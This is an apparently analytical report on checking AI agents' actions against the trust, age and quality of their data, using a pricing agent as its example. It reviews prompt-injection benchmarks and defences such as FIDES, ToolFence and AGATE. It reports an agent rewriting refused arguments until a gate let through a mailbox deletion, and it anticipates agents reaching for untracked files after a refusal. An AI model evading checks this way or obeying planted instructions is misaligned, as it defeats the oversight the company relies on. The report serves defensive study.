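| An outsider's planted instruction | Usually misses it | Removes it unless a maintainer admits it | Limits what the agent can do after reading it | Can keep out rows marked as untrusted |
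| Private data in a public message | No check | No check | Stops it if the data has the right label | Covers only what a query returns or writes |
| A price that the model made up | No check | No check | No check | Can stop it if the quote is a database row |

The table omits AI Guardian because Bigeye has not published its mechanism in comparable detail. None of the four checks catches every fault. GitHub's filter and FIDES, the two from large software companies, do not check data quality.

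### Whether a good pipeline is enough

Many data engineers would put nearly all the effort into the pipeline. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran say the data architecture should keep bad data away from the agent, since a better model can't repair a wrong price. Fixing a fault at the source helps dashboards and analysts as well as agents. Engineers can also fix it when the load fails at 02:10, rather than at 10:00 with a customer waiting.

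Checking every action also adds another component that can fail. At 50 milliseconds each, checks on 1,000 quotes a day take less than a minute in total. But if the service that makes the decision is available 99.9% of the time, it will be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and a cautious company will send no quotes during that time.

The pipeline can apply different age limits for different uses by publishing two versions of a table. The version for reports could accept prices up to 24 hours old, and the version for quotes could hide any price more than an hour old. Ordinary read permissions would then send each agent to the right version. This weakens the usual objection that a table can be fresh enough for a dashboard and too old for a quote. Separate versions are probably simpler than a policy engine for a handful of tables and two or three uses, but with 40 tables and five uses,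 the company would have 200 versions to maintain.

A stronger reply is that some of the relevant facts don't exist when the data loads. The pipeline can't account for an order for 500 units that a customer places the next morning, or a stranger's email that the agent reads just before it writes the quote. It can respond to an incident that somebody opens at 09:30 only by withdrawing the table from everyone. Even Sadalage and Chandrasekaran would wait until the agent acts to check the conditions for a refund.

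The two views are compatible if the company checks each condition as soon as the result can no longer change. A negative price is wrong for every use and will stay wrong, so the gate should reject it. The author of an email is already fixed when the agent reads it, so a filter or a label should be applied then. The age of a price, the size of the order and the history of the session can change until the agent sends the quote, so the final check should cover them. A sales total computed from thousands of rows is easiest to check inside the database, because the separate rows are no longer visible afterwards.

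A company that can build only one check should choose it based on what its agents do. If they mostly answer questions from internal tables, a gate on the riskiest tables will probably prevent the most errors. If they read text from outsiders and can make payments, the company should build the check that runs before an action.

### Closing the other routes

A check works only on requests that pass through it. InfoQ notes that the protections in GitHub's workflows don't cover jobs a team has written itself or agents it has given direct write permission. FIDES runs inside the agent's program, so a script that calls the quoting system directly would bypass it. Passant can't rewrite a query that the agent sends over its own connection to the database.

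The most reliable remedy is to withhold the credentials the agent would need to reach the quoting system or the database directly. The quoting system can accept requests only from the software that runs the check, and the database can accept the agent's queries only through Passant.

The company also has to consider other tools that can send a quote. An agent with a general email tool can write to a customer and promise Product X for $49.99 without calling `send_quote`. The company should either apply the quoting rule to outgoing email or take the email tool away.

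## Testing whether the checks work

Once a company has set up its checks and blocked ways to bypass them, it needs to measure how many bad actions and how much legitimate work they stop. Researchers have tested source-trust labels fairly often, usually by planting instructions in the data that an agent reads. They have rarely tested checks that use data freshness or quality to decide what an agent may do.

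### FIDES on AgentDojo

FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions, is a useful starting point because several later studies compare their systems with it. In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, which cover a simulated workspace, travel service, bank and Slack channel. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers checked the benchmark's count of successful attacks by hand and removed the harmless ones. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack:

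| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks stopped every attack with either planner, but FIDES completed more tasks under them, averaging 50% over the four settings compared with 42% for the ordinary planner. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead grew to 16 points. An undefended agent completed 84%, so security greatly reduced task completion. Some of that reduction was intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy blocks.

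The zeros also depend on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use, so the result shows that the rule works when the labels are right, but not how many attacks would succeed if somebody mislabelled a field.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Comparing 84% with 50% may make the checks look worse than they are. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that an undefended agent in real use normally has to ask a person before each consequential action. The older comparisons in effect gave the undefended agent unlimited approvals and the defended agent none.

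Their February study proposes two measures that correct for this. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across the tasks that an agent completes. The other measure is the completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

`TCR@k = tasks completed with k approvals or fewer / all tasks`

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, the researchers' own design, completed 59.1%. By this measure, labels more than double the share of tasks an agent can complete alone. This benefit applies only to companies that would otherwise have required those approvals.

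Prudentia gives its planning model the labels and each tool's policy, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But a reviewer who overlooks a planted instruction then lets through every action that follows from it. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

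Both measures assume that reviewers always decide correctly. Human-in-the-loop load also leaves out approvals on tasks that the agent goes on to fail, even though those approvals take reviewers just as much time. A company that adopts the measure should count every approval request.

### Refusals of honest work

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong refusals more closely. Its gate checks whether an operator or a genuine approval event permits an action. It also compares the text an agent is about to send or write with text the agent has read from registered sources.

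The 153 records of attack sequences that the study collected don't measure how well the gate works. The researchers ran 76 of the sequences without the gate, once on each of two agent platforms, for 152 runs. The 252 runs with the gate were a separate experiment on 63 scenarios, so the two sets of runs don't give success rates before and after adding the gate.

Twelve of the 63 scenarios involved business tools, such as refunds and messaging. The targeted call occurred in all twelve on a platform where the gate could only record calls, and in two on a platform where the gate could block them. However, the text that carried each scenario into the agent's context reached only the first platform in those rounds, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the difference as the effect of blocking.

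One of the two calls on the blocking platform shows that matching copied text fails when the agent paraphrases it. The gate refused an action because its arguments matched untrusted text. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a call to delete a simulated mailbox went through.

The gate also refused at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five happened because the agent had legitimately reused text from a file, and two because of a misleading match between file names. The eighth was correct under the rule as written. The researchers counted refusals, not failed tasks, so the agent may have finished some of the work another way.

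Legitimate reuse is hard to distinguish from leakage because both copy text from one place to another. For example, a pricing agent should copy $59.99 from the price table into a quote. When the researchers stopped scanning the descriptions that accompany commands and checked only the fields that carry data, four false refusals disappeared. This change did not help when the legitimate copy was in the data itself.

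### ToolFence and the arguments of a permitted call

An attacker can misuse a permitted tool, for example by changing the recipient of a payment the user asked for. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a system for such cases. A model that is never given untrusted content turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls and specifies where each important argument must come from. Ordinary software compares every call with the list. If a call isn't on the list, a second, isolated model decides whether the task needs it.

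The researchers tested four models on four benchmarks. One model's context window was too short for one benchmark, which left 15 combinations, and ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack rate in all of them. These are the results for Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Main kind of attack | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
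| AgentDojo | Instructions in data | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Instructions in data and poisoned memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many records | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

AgentLAB shows that a system can score perfectly on AgentDojo and still be vulnerable to attack. Its attacks add small pieces of false information over the course of a task until the harmful step looks necessary. Li and colleagues report that the isolated model can then approve permissions that are too broad.

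They also removed one part of ToolFence at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the checks on arguments, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, and the agent completed only slightly more tasks. Without the isolated model, successful attacks stayed at about 5%, but completed tasks under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. The fixed checks therefore provided most of the security, and the isolated model recovered legitimate work that the first list had omitted.

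Another test replayed 551 proposed actions, of which 285 were unauthorised and 227 legitimate. The researchers excluded the other 39, which were model errors. The software accepted 89% of the unauthorised actions when it checked only the tool name, and 1.75% when it also checked the argument's source, the stage of the task and the number of uses. It accepted every legitimate action throughout.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the checks on stage and number of uses stopped 226 of the 285 actions, and the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated actions to the set specifically to test those checks. The five actions that got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, so no check on where a value came from could catch them.

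On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, or 10.3 seconds instead of 6.3.

### What newer models do to AgentDojo

AgentDojo is losing its value as a security test for the strongest models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, May 2026, since revised) uses AgentDojo's Slack tasks to test Elba, a system in which agents write small programs and a type checker rejects those that break a policy. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted attack in all 105 combinations of 21 user tasks and five attack goals, even with policy enforcement switched off.

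If an agent resists every attack without a policy, a policy that does nothing also gets a perfect score. The benchmark can still measure how much useful work a policy prevents, but not whether the policy adds security. The finding covers one of AgentDojo's four settings and only five attacker goals. The agents also ran inside Elba or CaMeL, an earlier design that keeps trusted and untrusted data structurally separate even when the policy is off. The benchmark still works for other models, such as Qwen3-max, which followed 21.2% of the planted instructions in the ToolFence tests.

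Resisting a published list of attacks is also much easier than resisting an attacker who adapts. Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. They therefore simulated the worst case by making any part of the agent that read a planted instruction carry it out. Each model faced 735 runs. Policies reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 16–42%, depending on the model, to zero, but they also reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351.

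It is probably better to test a check by assuming that the model has already failed and measuring what the surrounding software still prevents, because the result does not go out of date when a better model is released.

### Whether models heed labels

A company might want to show the model the labels and let it decide what to do, instead of enforcing them. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) tested how much labels change what a model does. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks, each with one correct next action, and added a statement to each task. They then varied only the line of text that marked the statement's source as trusted or untrusted.

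When the statement competed with the correct answer, changing the marker changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% when the statement supported the answer. The models therefore responded to the marker, mostly in the right direction, but did not follow it fully. Adding a competing statement marked as untrusted raised the five models' error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, even though the prompt included instructions on which sources had authority.

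That written policy lowered the average error rate, which was 14.9% without it. The effect varied greatly between models. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%, which could be due to chance.

Untrusted text can also have an influence that appears only when better evidence is missing. In one task, the current user had authorised two bags and an old preference was for four. The model answered two. It answered four when the current authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was also removed. This pattern, which a test using only complete data would miss, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons.

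The tasks deliberately contained conflicting information, so these percentages are not failure rates for deployed agents. All five models are open-weight, and stronger models may do better. The markers were plain text in the prompt, not labels from a real retrieval system.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) reports a similar result for freshness. Agents inherited a set of memories and could check only some of them. Showing the agents freshness information did not make them measurably more likely to check the memory that mattered. The experiment used only one memory store and one wording. According to the paper, the result is not evidence that freshness signals can't work.

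A model can also describe data correctly and then take the wrong action. In October 2026, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues studied this in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, using agents that matched columns from two brain-imaging datasets to standard meanings. "Label" here means the name given to a column, such as "diagnosis", not a trust label. In each of 230 cases, the agent proposed a name and chose to accept the match, repair it, abstain or refer it to a person.

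Showing the model Gemma4 an earlier proposal to check raised its agreement with the reference actions from 40.9% to 83.0%, but its agreement with the reference names only from 85.7% to 87.0%. Scoring only the names would have missed almost all of the change. With the smaller model Qwen3, the same information raised the share of cases in which the agent tried to commit to something the evidence did not support from 20.0% to 35.2%. The reference answers came from rules, not independent experts, so the figures measure consistency more than correctness.

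A pricing agent could fail in the same way if it correctly described a price as three days old but quoted it anyway. Tests should therefore score the quote as well as the description.

These results are a good reason not to leave the final decision to the model, but labels can still be useful to it. Prudentia needed fewer approvals because its model knew the labels, and its security did not depend on the model obeying them because separate software checked each call. A model can also be of some use as a judge. In the ToolFence tests, having a model judge every call let 7.0% of attacks succeed, compared with 5.1% for the full system, but it doubled the running time. The model can plan with the rules in mind, and in some cases advise on exceptions, while fixed software makes the decision.

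### Experiments on freshness and quality

Very few published experiments use a data quality signal to allow or block an agent's actions, and the closest ones are simulations. There appears to be no controlled test in a working company that compares losses with and without such a check.

The closest test is a single-author working paper, *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026). It gave agents a stock-ordering task in which the cheapest order depends on the unit price, supplied outdated prices, and compared the cost of each order with the cost of the order the same agent placed at the true price. Across four Anthropic models that differ about fifteenfold in price, the outdated unit prices led to materially wrong orders in 60% to 62% of cases. None of the models explicitly flagged the data as doubtful.

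The models saw the prices without their dates, so they could not tell that the prices were old. The result is not evidence that a model would ignore a date it could see. A formula that calculated the best order for the wrong price predicted the failures closely, so most of the damage came from the input rather than poor reasoning. In a pilot, old prices hardly affected an agent with a vaguer prompt, but only because it made little use of any price and ordered badly throughout.

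Besanson's gate checks properties of the data, such as its age and structure, just before an action. It can then block the action, refer it to a person or substitute a known good value. The gate caught all the outdated prices and all the changes in table structure, while a checker that saw only the values caught none of them. Both missed every change of unit and every wrong value that looked plausible. The gate's perfect scores are unsurprising, because the simulation supplied accurate dates for the rule to compare. Its misses are more useful, because they show that a gate catches only the faults somebody has written a check for. Besanson also reports that the gate did not achieve recovery across the whole set of orders.

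He gives an upper limit on the share of actions that go wrong despite a gate:

`ε × ρ × (1 − d × s)`

Here ε is the share of actions with bad data, ρ is the largest chance that bad data changes the action materially, d is the share of bad data the gate detects, and s is the share of detected cases it repairs. If 2% of 10,000 orders have bad data and 60% of those go wrong, the company places 120 wrong orders. A gate that detects half of the bad data and repairs 90% of what it detects leaves up to 66 wrong orders. If the company has no good value to substitute, better detection helps only if it is prepared to stop the order.

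Gao, Gorskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Data Facts*, tested a simpler check that makes an agent reject any dataset older than a limit set by the dataset's producer. They report that decision errors fell from 37.6% to 8.8%, but their figures don't fit together well. The reported detection rate for stale data is 76.6%, while 312 detections and 44 misses give 87.6%. They also define an error as accepting stale data, so an agent with no check should have been wrong in all 356 stale cases out of 500, or 71%, not 37.6%. The check plausibly reduces errors, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. It also controls only whether an agent may use data, not whether it may take a particular action.

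Two benchmarks give reasons for caution about age limits. *ChurnBench* (2026) attributes staleness to how a company schedules refreshes, not to the age of the cached copy. *StaleBench* (2026) finds that timestamp rules usually rank the current fact first if the timestamps are clean, but not for the facts that change most. Even when the current fact ranks first, the old version stays in the model's input and contradicts it. When a model had to answer from what it received, two setups that returned the same top result for every query were 29.5 points apart in one comparison and 65.6 in another. A test that only checks whether the newest price ranks first can therefore miss a model quoting the wrong price.

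### A rating that is right one time in four

With so little published evidence, a company has to test its own rating. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions and 2% of them rest on bad data. The rating catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good data | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

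The check stops 160 bad actions, misses 40 and holds up 490 good ones, so only about one in four of its 650 flags is right. This happens even though the rating is not especially poor, because good actions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If only 0.5% of actions had bad data, about one flag in 13 would be right with the same rating.

At $6 each, the 650 reviews still save money if reviewers catch all 160 errors and each error would have cost more than about $24. For half the flags to be right, the rating could wrongly flag at most 1.6% of good actions.

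Overall accuracy is a poor guide. This rating is right about 94.7% of actions, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. The company should measure these figures instead, separately for each kind of action and fault:

- the share of bad actions that the check catches, here 80%;
- the share of good actions that it holds up, here 5%;
- the share of flags that are right, here 25%;
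- the money lost through missed errors;
- the share of tasks that agents complete, with and without the check;
- the number of approvals, including those for tasks that later fail;
- the time the check adds to each action.

The misses are the hardest to count, because nobody normally reviews an action without a flag. In the example, a random sample of 500 unflagged actions would contain about two of the 40 bad ones, and about one such sample in nine would contain none. The company can measure the catch rate with less work by adding known faults to a test copy of its data. If it plants 200 old prices and the check catches 160, the true catch rate for that fault is probably between 74% and 85%. Planted faults only cover errors that somebody has thought of, so the random sample is still necessary.

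### Replaying past actions

Past actions let a company test a new rule without risking a real quote. For each one, it needs the request, the identifiers of the data behind it, the signals as they stood at the time, the decision and the result. For the pricing agent, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose a period and include every quote from it, not just those that led to complaints.
2. Establish whether each quoted price was right at that moment, using the history in the system where managers set prices.
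3. Set the clock to the time of the quote. A price that was eight hours old in October must not appear two months old in December.
4. Hide later information. If somebody opened an incident at 11:00, the rule must not use it for a quote sent at 10:00.
5. Run the rule, fill in the table of right and wrong flags, and work out the money at stake.
6. Change one deciding fact in each case, such as making the load 32 hours old instead of eight, and run the rule again. Require a correct decision on both versions.
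7. Adjust the limits on the earlier months and keep the last month for a final test.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues show why the sixth step matters with a control that always repeated its first answer. It scored perfectly on the original cases but zero on pairs where one piece of deciding evidence had changed. Their rule-based gate was right on both versions in 55 of 58 pairs. They did not run this test on the language models.

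Replay depends on complete records. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the history of all 63 scenarios on both platforms, and it matched the live version each time. But both versions came from the same stored events, so a match would not reveal a missing event. On another platform, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and no event recorded it. The company should therefore compare the agent's log with the quoting system's own list of quotes sent. If the system's list contains more quotes than the log, some went out without passing the check.

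Replay also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal that never happened. It might fetch a newer price, give up, or rewrite the request until it passes, as the agent with the simulated mailbox did. To find out, the company has to run the agent on a copy of its systems, with a quoting tool that records each message without sending it. The run should continue after the first refusal, and the company should score the last quote the agent tries to send.

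## Introducing and running the system

Replays and test copies can't reproduce everything that happens in a working week, so a company should introduce the rule in steps. The safest order is to log what the rule would have decided, then send doubtful actions to a person, then enforce the rule for irreversible actions, and finally enforce it for all other actions.

### Google's experience with rating devices

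The closest published account of such a rollout is *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), which describes a Google programme that rates employees' laptops and phones instead of data. Software gives each device a trust tier based on facts such as its encryption and security patches. Each application has a minimum tier, and a device below that tier can't use it.

Before enforcing the policy, Google simulated it on records of network traffic and looked for services that would stop working. It found some that staff had supposedly shut down. The first live policy copied the existing access rules and applied only to untrusted devices, which avoided disrupting employees. Google could try policy changes on a small percentage of devices first.

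Google (2019) reported taking several years to put most of the basics in place. A pricing rule with four signals is a much smaller job, but it needs the same preparation. McDonald and Harl (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, recommend auditing the records before access depends on them, because any large inventory almost certainly contains errors. For the price table, the team could compare a month of load records with the pipeline's logs.

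A gradual rollout can still miss a fault. On 29 May 2025, Google added a check to Service Control, the software that applies policies to requests for its cloud services. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, such a change on 12 June led to errors across Google's cloud products. A pricing rule could likewise run in logging mode for a month without a load failing, so the team should break a test feed on purpose at every stage.

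### Evidence for each step

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran propose four stages of autonomy for agents and argue that promotion should depend on evidence. They don't specify how much, but a company could combine their stages with the rule like this:

| Stage | Agent and people | Rule | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent recommends; a person decides and acts | Logs its decision and stops nothing | Nearly every quote has its signals, the log matches the quoting system, and the rule catches planted faults |
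| Supervised | The agent prepares each action and waits for approval | Advises the reviewer at first, then binds for irreversible actions | Reviewers who can't see the rule's decision reach the same one on most quotes, and the rule is right in most disagreements |
| Autonomous with guardrails | The agent acts alone within limits that people set | Binds for every action | Errors cost less than reviews would, including in weeks with a price change or a failed load |
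| Full autonomy | The agent carries out all actions; people make spot checks | Still binds | Spot checks must keep giving the same result |

In the supervised stage, a reviewer can at first approve a payment even if the rule would have refused it. Once the rule becomes binding, the reviewer needs a formal override with a written reason. The rule should become binding for irreversible actions first, because a wrong refusal usually just delays a payment, while a wrong payment can lose the full amount. If an agent is already making payments alone, the company should require a reviewer's approval for them from the first day and use logging mode only for quotes.

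How long each stage takes depends on how often errors occur. An agent that sends 1,000 quotes a day, 2% of them with bad data, produces 200 bad quotes in ten working days. One that makes 20 payments a day, 0.5% of them with bad data, produces about 13 bad payments in six months. Even if the rule caught all 13, it might still miss up to one in five in the long run, so the company would also need to test it with planted faults.

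The fourth stage conflicts with another recommendation by Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, that a person should approve every irreversible action at every stage. An agent that makes payments would therefore never reach the fourth stage, and the third is probably the sensible end point for most companies. When a new model, tool or pipeline is introduced, the affected actions should also return to supervision until the team has repeated the tests.

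### What a decision record should contain

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe a bank's agent that approves a $2.4 million letter of credit in about 30 seconds. Six months later, a regulator asks why it was approved. They recommend full logging from the first day, with an entry for each step, the sources consulted and the agent's reasoning.

The reasoning helps engineers find faults, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's account of its own decision can leave out what influenced it. The policy engine's decision is easier to explain, since anyone with the same inputs and the same version of the rule can run it again. For a quote that a person approved, the record might contain:

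| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | 20 units of Product X at $49.99, at 10:10 on 4 December |
| Identities | The pricing agent, acting for a named sales representative |
| Signals as read | Load `prices-2026-12-03`, finished at 02:10 on 3 December; both checks passed; no open incidents |
| Issuers | The loading job and the monitor, with the results of the signature checks |
| Age at the decision | 32 hours |
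| Session | Trusted, with identifiers for everything the model had read |
| Rule | Version 14, with a limit of 24 hours |
| Outcome and reason | Ask a person, because the price is too old and the live system is down |
| Approval or override | A named manager approved the quote at 10:16 after phoning the pricing team |
| Result | The quoting system's number for the quote it sent |

The record should hold the signals themselves, because a later lookup might return a newer load or an incident that nobody had reported at the time. The policy engine should write the record to a store that the agent can't change. At 3 kilobytes each, the records of 1,000 quotes a day come to about 1.1 gigabytes a year, so storage costs are no reason to leave fields out. The company also has to keep old versions of the rule, or the version number in the record will be useless.

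### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone uses in this category include employment, education and credit assessment. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that quotes product prices probably would not.

Three articles matter here:

- Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the company using the system to monitor it.
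- Under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for a company that uses a high-risk system. The company must also make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

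These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles. They will apply to the listed stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often change an agent's model and tools, so an agent may not stay exempt for long.

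Article 12 doesn't mention signal issuers, data ages or rule versions. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the database checked and the people who verified the result. The record in the table therefore goes further than the article's wording. The legal minimum of six months can also be too short. In the letter-of-credit example, a bank that deleted its logs at six months might have just lost the answer. A company should keep the record of a quote for at least as long as the customer can dispute it.

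### Six failures to expect in operation

| Failure | Symptom | First remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating outlives the data | The table has changed since its certification | End the certification when the table changes | Anticipated for data; Google has had related faults in device records |
| Owners certify too freely | More certified tables, with more faults in each | Audit a random sample | Anticipated |
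| A monitoring outage blocks everything | Refusals jump within minutes, all for the same reason | Treat "no rating" differently from "bad rating" | Real incidents at Google and Cloudflare |
| Reviewers approve without reading | Approvals take seconds and planted errors get through | Send fewer requests, with better evidence | High approval rates in practice, but no measure here of how many were careless |
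| The agent turns to a worse source | Refusals are followed by reads of unlabelled files | Fix the list of fallback sources | Anticipated, with a related case in a laboratory test |
| Bad data comes to light after the agent has acted | An incident covers a load that agents have already used | Trace the load to the actions | Anticipated for agents |

### Ratings that no longer match the data

At Google, typing errors, swapped identifiers and missing information caused devices to lose access by mistake. Repairs also caused problems, because staff moved parts between machines. Osborn and colleagues report that a single record could contain data about two devices, and that separating the data might require someone to inspect the hardware.

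A data catalogue can still show a table as "certified" after an engineer has rebuilt it under its old name. Google addressed a similar problem with devices by giving each one a digital certificate. Its software treats a machine whose certificate has changed as a new device, and lowers the trust assigned to two machines with the same certificate. A company could similarly tie a table's certification to its structure and the code that builds it, so that a rebuilt or copied table starts uncertified.

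Google's software also reassesses a device when its updates stop arriving, and gives the most trusted devices the shortest-lived credentials. Under a similar rule for data, an organisation might renew a certification for payments every month and one for internal reports twice a year.

### When certification becomes valuable

Osborn and colleagues found that Google's device inventory became more accurate once access depended on it. The same may not happen with certification. Software collected many of the facts about Google's devices, but a data owner uses judgement to certify a table and benefits from being lenient. If certifying the price table removes the need for 1,000 reviews a day at $6 each, the sales department saves $6,000 a day.

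The company can detect inflation by comparing random samples of certified and uncertified tables. If 8 of 100 certified tables and 9 of 100 uncertified ones have a serious fault, an agent learns almost nothing from the certification. Publishing these results for each certifier would give owners a reason to be careful. Using an independent certifier, as proposed earlier for the price table, would remove much of the conflict of interest.

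The company should also make it easy to withdraw a certification. If withdrawal stops every quote, an owner with doubts will be tempted to wait until the end of the quarter. If it only sends quotes to a reviewer, the owner has less reason to delay.

### When the monitor fails

On 14 December 2020, Google locked people out of Gmail, YouTube and other services for 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. The login service rejects outdated account data for security reasons, as SiliconANGLE (2020) reports. IT World Canada gives the sequence:

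1. Parts of an old system wrongly reported that the login service was using no resources.
2. A grace period on resource limits hid the error at first.
3. When the grace period ended, an automated system cut the service's storage, and its database could no longer accept updates.
4. Within minutes most of the account data counted as outdated, and the service refused logins.

Most of those accounts had probably not changed in the meantime. Refusing logins was still defensible, because an old record might admit somebody whose access Google had just removed. Refusing a small quote is harder to defend. The incident also shows that a silent grace period is dangerous, so the system should alert somebody when one begins.

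Cloudflare, which protects websites, had a different failure on 18 November 2025. It scores web traffic so that customers can block automated visitors, and a faulty file broke the scoring. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on its older system every visitor received a score of zero, and customers with blocking rules turned away many legitimate visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the score were unaffected. On the newer system, websites returned errors instead. A missing score should therefore have its own value, such as "unknown", so that rules can handle it separately.

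If the monitor and the live pricing system were both down for a day, the pricing agent's rule would send 1,000 quotes to reviewers, or nearly 17 hours of work at a minute each. The company can avoid much of this work because each price comes with its load time, which lets the software work out the price's age even when the monitor is down. Only the list of open incidents goes out of date. The company could let small quotes use the last known list for 30 minutes while it holds large quotes and payments.

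After the June 2025 outage, Google promised to isolate the parts of Service Control and let requests through if a check stops working, according to the copy of its report on Ventrata's status page. That suits a check on usage limits, where a missed check usually does little harm. If a payment agent's requests were handled the same way, an attacker would have a reason to crash the monitor that checks them.

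The tools for repairing the system must also work during an outage. Most users could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because its login page relied on a service that had failed, and Google's first public report in June 2025 was delayed by about an hour because its status page was also down. The switch that suspends the pricing rule should not depend on the rule, the monitor or the login system they use.

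Decision records can speed up diagnosis if they show which version of the ratings was used for each refusal, because engineers can then quickly see whether all the refusals come from one version. Cloudflare's system produced good and bad files in turn, so its network kept recovering and failing, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic by installing an earlier file. Recovery can also take longer than the outage. In March 2020, Google Cloud's access-management system had 3.5 hours of errors but 14 hours of stale data (Google Cloud, 2020). A company should therefore check its ratings again before it lifts any emergency measures.

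### Approvals that nobody reads

A company can test how carefully its reviewers check requests by planting bad quotes in the review queue and blocking them from reaching customers. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 19% and 64%. This estimate is rough, but enough to show that review can't be the main defence.

A low catch rate also lowers the threshold for acting without review, so reviewers receive fewer quotes and have more time for each one. The company should plant new errors after the change to see whether the catch rate improves. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which would be hard to show if they have only five seconds per request.

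### The way round a refusal

If the rule blocks an old price, an agent still trying to finish its task may find `pricelist_final_v3.xlsx` on a shared drive and quote from that. There seems to be no published incident of exactly this kind. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an agent rewrote a refused request until it passed, and Google found existing workflows that let its employees get round restrictions.

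The quoting rule blocks a price taken from the spreadsheet if it assigns unlabelled data the lowest trust level. It can't stop the agent from using the spreadsheet in an internal report or an email, where the rules may be looser. The company should therefore record which source the agent reads after each refusal, and send an alert the first time it uses an untracked one. Bigeye's *Agent Trust Hub for compliance teams* (2026) describes a product that flags such sources. Naming an approved alternative in the refusal also makes the agent less likely to search for its own.

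### Finding the actions that used bad data

At 14:00 on 4 December, the pricing team discovers that the load from 02:10 that morning contained wrong prices. The team opens an incident on the load, which stops new quotes from using it. It then has to find the actions that already used the load, directly or through a table computed from it.

Lineage connects the load to the tables derived from it, and the decision records connect those tables to actions. This illustrative query follows both:

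```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(id) AS (
  SELECT 'prices-2026-12-04'
  UNION
  SELECT l.output_id
  FROM lineage l
  JOIN affected a ON l.input_id = a.id
)
SELECT DISTINCT d.action_id, d.reversibility
FROM decisions d
JOIN decision_inputs i ON i.decision_id = d.id
JOIN affected a ON a.id = i.data_id
WHERE d.executed = true;
```

The first part of the query lists the bad load and everything the pipeline computed from it, directly or indirectly. The second part finds the actions that used anything on that list. Without the last line, the query also returns refused actions, which is useful because a wrong value may have blocked a good quote.

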